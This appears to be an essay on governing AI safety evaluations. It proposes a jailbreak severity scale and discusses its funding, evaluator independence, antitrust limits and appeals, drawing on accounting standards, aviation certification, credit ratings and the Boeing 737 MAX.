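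For almost thirty years, the board was funded by publication sales and voluntary contributions, many from accounting firms and from companies that had to follow its rules. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced the contributions with a compulsory fee on listed companies, in proportion to their market value. The money still comes from companies that must follow the rules, but they can no longer withhold it because they dislike a rule.

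The board's two attempts to change how companies account for share options suggest that the fee helped. In 1993 it proposed that companies count options given to employees as an expense, which would have cut reported profits. Companies lobbied hard, the Senate voted 88 to 9 against the idea, and the board settled for requiring disclosure. When it tried again in 2004, the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 to restrict the rule, but the Senate did not act and the board went ahead. The scandals had also weakened the companies' case by then, so the fee was probably only part of the reason, and a fee cannot stop Congress from overriding a board.

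A body for AI test methods could copy this arrangement. If it cost $40 million a year and developers paid in proportion to their AI revenue, a company with a quarter of the total revenue would pay $10 million whether or not it liked the latest version of the method. That budget seems realistic, since METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Public backing would be harder to get. The SEC had authority over accounting standards that it could lend to FASB, but no American agency has a general power to set safety tests for frontier models.

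### One accepted way to comply

Aviation regulators leave more room for alternatives. RTCA, a private non-profit, brings together engineers from aircraft makers, suppliers and government. One of its committees worked with a European counterpart to write DO-178C, the main standard for software in aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to show that software meets the safety regulations, but a company can propose another method if it can persuade the FAA that the result is as good.

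The standard sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must check much of the work. The objectives concern planning, evidence and checking rather than a fixed set of test questions, which is probably why the standard goes out of date slowly. RTCA published the previous version in 1992 and the current one in 2011, after nearly seven years of work.

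An AI regulator could follow the FAA's approach by accepting a common jailbreak scale while letting a developer show that its own scale is at least as strict. This would suit companies that have spent years on their internal levels. But the FAA has engineers who can judge an unusual proposal, and CAISI might struggle to judge five such proposals at once.

### Raters chosen by the companies they rated

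Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors bought the ratings until around 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies and banks that issue the debt. Regulators made the ratings more valuable by writing them into rules on what banks and funds could hold.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged home loans into securities and needed top ratings to sell them. A bank could show its plans to several agencies and hire the one with the most favourable view. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A that year, according to the official inquiry into the crisis.

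Bad models were partly to blame, because the credit rating agencies had little data on what would happen if house prices fell nationwide. But a basic safeguard was also missing, because the companies being rated chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

A developer can shop for a lenient rating even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a jailbreak should be rated High, and each evaluator independently has a 30 percent chance of rating it Medium. A developer that hires one evaluator has a 30 percent chance of getting a Medium. If it can hire three and publish whichever rating it likes, the chance of getting at least one Medium is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. Adding evaluators therefore makes the problem worse unless the developer has to publish all the results.

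In 2010, Congress considered having a public board assign credit raters and told the SEC to study the idea. The SEC studied it but never adopted it, and issuers still choose and pay most rating agencies.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf. Under the older system, those employees dealt directly with FAA staff. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the company selected and managed them itself.

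The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the amount MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser each time from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the FAA, and that key FAA certification engineers said they had not known about it. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

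The missing safeguard was a reviewer independent of Boeing who would see changes made after the original assessment. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people who act for it and allowed penalties for interfering with them. Following a good software standard would not have been enough, because investigators mainly faulted the system's design and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, not the coding.

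AI developers also change their models late, and often know about changes that outside testers don't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. It is preparing to sell or supply that service, but the Boeing case supports its argument. A maintainer could require a new rating whenever a developer changes a model or its safeguards in a way that could affect the score.

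### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) directly addresses shopping for lenient evaluators. Under its proposals, agencies would rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and could assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Government or a common industry fund could pay them. Anthropic also suggests cooling-off periods before evaluators take jobs elsewhere.

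Under the framework, the national AI safety institute would work with intelligence agencies to develop and maintain tests of cyber capability. In the same month, Anthropic began drafting its own jailbreak scale with other companies. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic intends to hand the scale over, but no plan to do so is publicly known.

Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the enforcing agency. The agency might have to sue before it could impose a remedy, and it would have to treat models of equal capability alike. These protections are sensible, and Anthropic had a particular interest in them because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in March.

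OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give CAISI a larger role but no power to block model releases. CAISI would write standards, certify assessors and be required to evaluate the most capable models before release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. With its present staff, CAISI could often miss deadlines. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, reads the document as an attempt to concentrate responsibility in CAISI and keep power away from the NSA, and strongly agrees with that aim. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using unevaluated frontier systems, which would reward companies that already work with CAISI, including OpenAI.

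By the autumn OpenAI was less willing to wait for government. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, proposed that leading developers build voluntary standards "with or without government support", starting with how they monitor their models for misaligned behaviour. Lehane described these standards as a complement to mandatory federal rules. The post also endorsed four California bills, including one to designate independent assessors and another to regulate AI auditors. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for linked national and international standards, with the United States leading. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, offered a starting point for shared safety standards.

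OpenAI also takes part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and Appia, and it is reportedly planning another standards body with Google and Anthropic. A company with people in every forum can influence whichever one succeeds. A university or a small evaluator can't afford to staff them all, so a process that is formally open to everyone can still produce a text that mostly reflects the largest companies' views.

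The White House has so far been content to let industry take the lead. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the top companies needed to reach a consensus because "they haven't agreed on anything".

Critics want government to write the rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a handful of powerful developers now write their own with virtually no oversight. It proposes a common hazard scale, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish the scale within six months, which looks optimistic for that many agencies. The objection is strongest for thresholds, because how much danger the public should accept is a political question, and weaker for the details of a test, where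 the agencies would need the developers' help anyway.

### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators have set out their own terms for payment, publication and access in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories. Under these terms, no developer may own or govern an evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. Funding must continue after an unflattering report. Evaluators keep editorial control, and developers can request redactions only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy.

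Several signatories would benefit from the demand for embedded evaluators because they run organisations that would get this work. But the conditions are strict enough to exclude some likely candidates. In October, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Accenture also has a large business partnership with Anthropic, which seems to conflict with the ban on other significant business.

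Evaluators can depend on the industry through personal ties as well as money. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers, but Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that such ties are common among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, many of which share donors and staff with the industry or the effective altruism movement.

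*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found several gaps in AEF-1, the forum's more detailed standard for independence. Its employment check misses people who recently left the developer or have a job offer from it. The standard requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Most of these gaps look fairly easy to close with a longer disclosure form and a waiting period of a year or two.

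Evaluators' reliance on developers for future access is harder to fix. An evaluator that writes a harsh report may not be invited back, and pooled funding would not change that. Developers also still decide much of what evaluators see and publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors but judged the agreements short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. A legal right of access, or random assignment of evaluators as Anthropic suggests, would probably do more for evaluators' independence than any rule about money.

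### When rivals agree on conditions for release

Competition law limits what developers can agree on. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. If five rivals agree only on how to score a jailbreak, each still decides what to do about the score. But an agreement not to release any model with a jailbreak rated High would jointly restrict what customers can buy, and a court might ask whether safety was the real reason for it.

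Companies that agree on a standard for safety reasons can still break competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. A common standard can also discourage companies from exceeding it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers would face less legal risk if any agreed safeguards were a minimum that each company remained free to exceed.

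Anthropic has asked for a legal safe harbour for sharing jailbreak data and defensive research, which seems fairly uncontroversial. OpenAI has asked for legal certainty for broader collaboration on safety, and Lehane has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. An agreement on such standards carries much more legal risk because it directly limits output. Developers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. It would be simpler for developers to help write the method and for a public authority to set the conditions for release.

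Standards bodies can be liable too. In 1971 an executive at McDonnell & Miller, which made safety devices for boilers, helped draft a letter asking the American Society of Mechanical Engineers about a design like that of a new competitor, Hydrolevel. The chairman of the responsible committee, who had helped with the letter, wrote an unfavourable reply. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to turn customers away from Hydrolevel. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although its leadership had not approved the scheme. Congress has since limited the damages that open standards bodies face, but not the damages that participating companies face. The AI equivalent would be a committee on which one developer's employees could rate a jailbreak of a rival's model Critical.

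### Revising the method and settling disputes

The parts of a jailbreak scale go out of date at different speeds, so each part needs its own timetable.

| Part | How often it might change | How |
|---|---|---|
| Axes, formula and levels | Every year or two | Public draft, at least 60 days for comment, written replies to the main objections |
| List of tools attackers already have | Every three months | Short comment period, dated list |
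| Worked examples | After each important dispute | Added with the reasons |
| Urgent corrections | At any time | Immediate effect, expiring after 90 days unless the maintainer confirms them after comment |

Every rating should include the version of the scale, the date of the tool list and the four axis scores. Readers could then tell whether a jailbreak dropped from High to Medium because the developer fixed something, attackers had better tools, or the maintainer changed the formula. Before adopting a new formula, the maintainer could score the same hundred past jailbreaks under both versions and publish how many changed level. Old versions also need an end date, or users will keep choosing whichever version suits them.

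Appeals should be open to the developer, the person who reported the jailbreak and affected governments. The developer could publish its axis scores, and the person appealing would have to say which score was wrong and why. Three raters with no ties to either side would then score the jailbreak separately, without seeing the disputed rating, and the majority would decide. If each rater has a 30 percent chance of wrongly calling a High jailbreak Medium, the majority will be wrong about 22 percent of the time. By comparison, someone who could choose among three such raters would have a 66 percent chance of finding a lenient one. The improvement requires the raters' errors to be independent. A panel can't correct a mistake in the tool list that all three rely on, so the list should be open to appeal too.

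Appeals need quick decisions because a jailbreak is most dangerous before the developer repairs it. A panel might have ten working days to decide, with the higher rating in force until then. Developers would object that a false alarm could force them to restrict a product for two weeks. A quick preliminary review could dismiss weak appeals, and the panel could publish its reasons once a repair was in place.

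The remaining safeguard is to have different parties write the scale, apply it and enforce the results. An independent board with compulsory funding could write it. Institutes and licensed evaluators not chosen by the developer could apply it, and regulators or customers could decide the consequences of each level. The board would then gain nothing from a lenient score, and an enforcer that wanted a harsher result could not quietly rewrite the test.

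Complete separation would be difficult in a field this small. Many of the people qualified to sit on an appeal panel have worked for a developer, hope to, or have a spouse who works for one. A strict rule might leave too few raters for an urgent case. The board could instead publish each rater's interests and let either side object to a rater. It could also bring in security specialists from outside AI to judge what attackers can already do. They would know less about language models, but judging capability gain depends mainly on knowledge of hacking.
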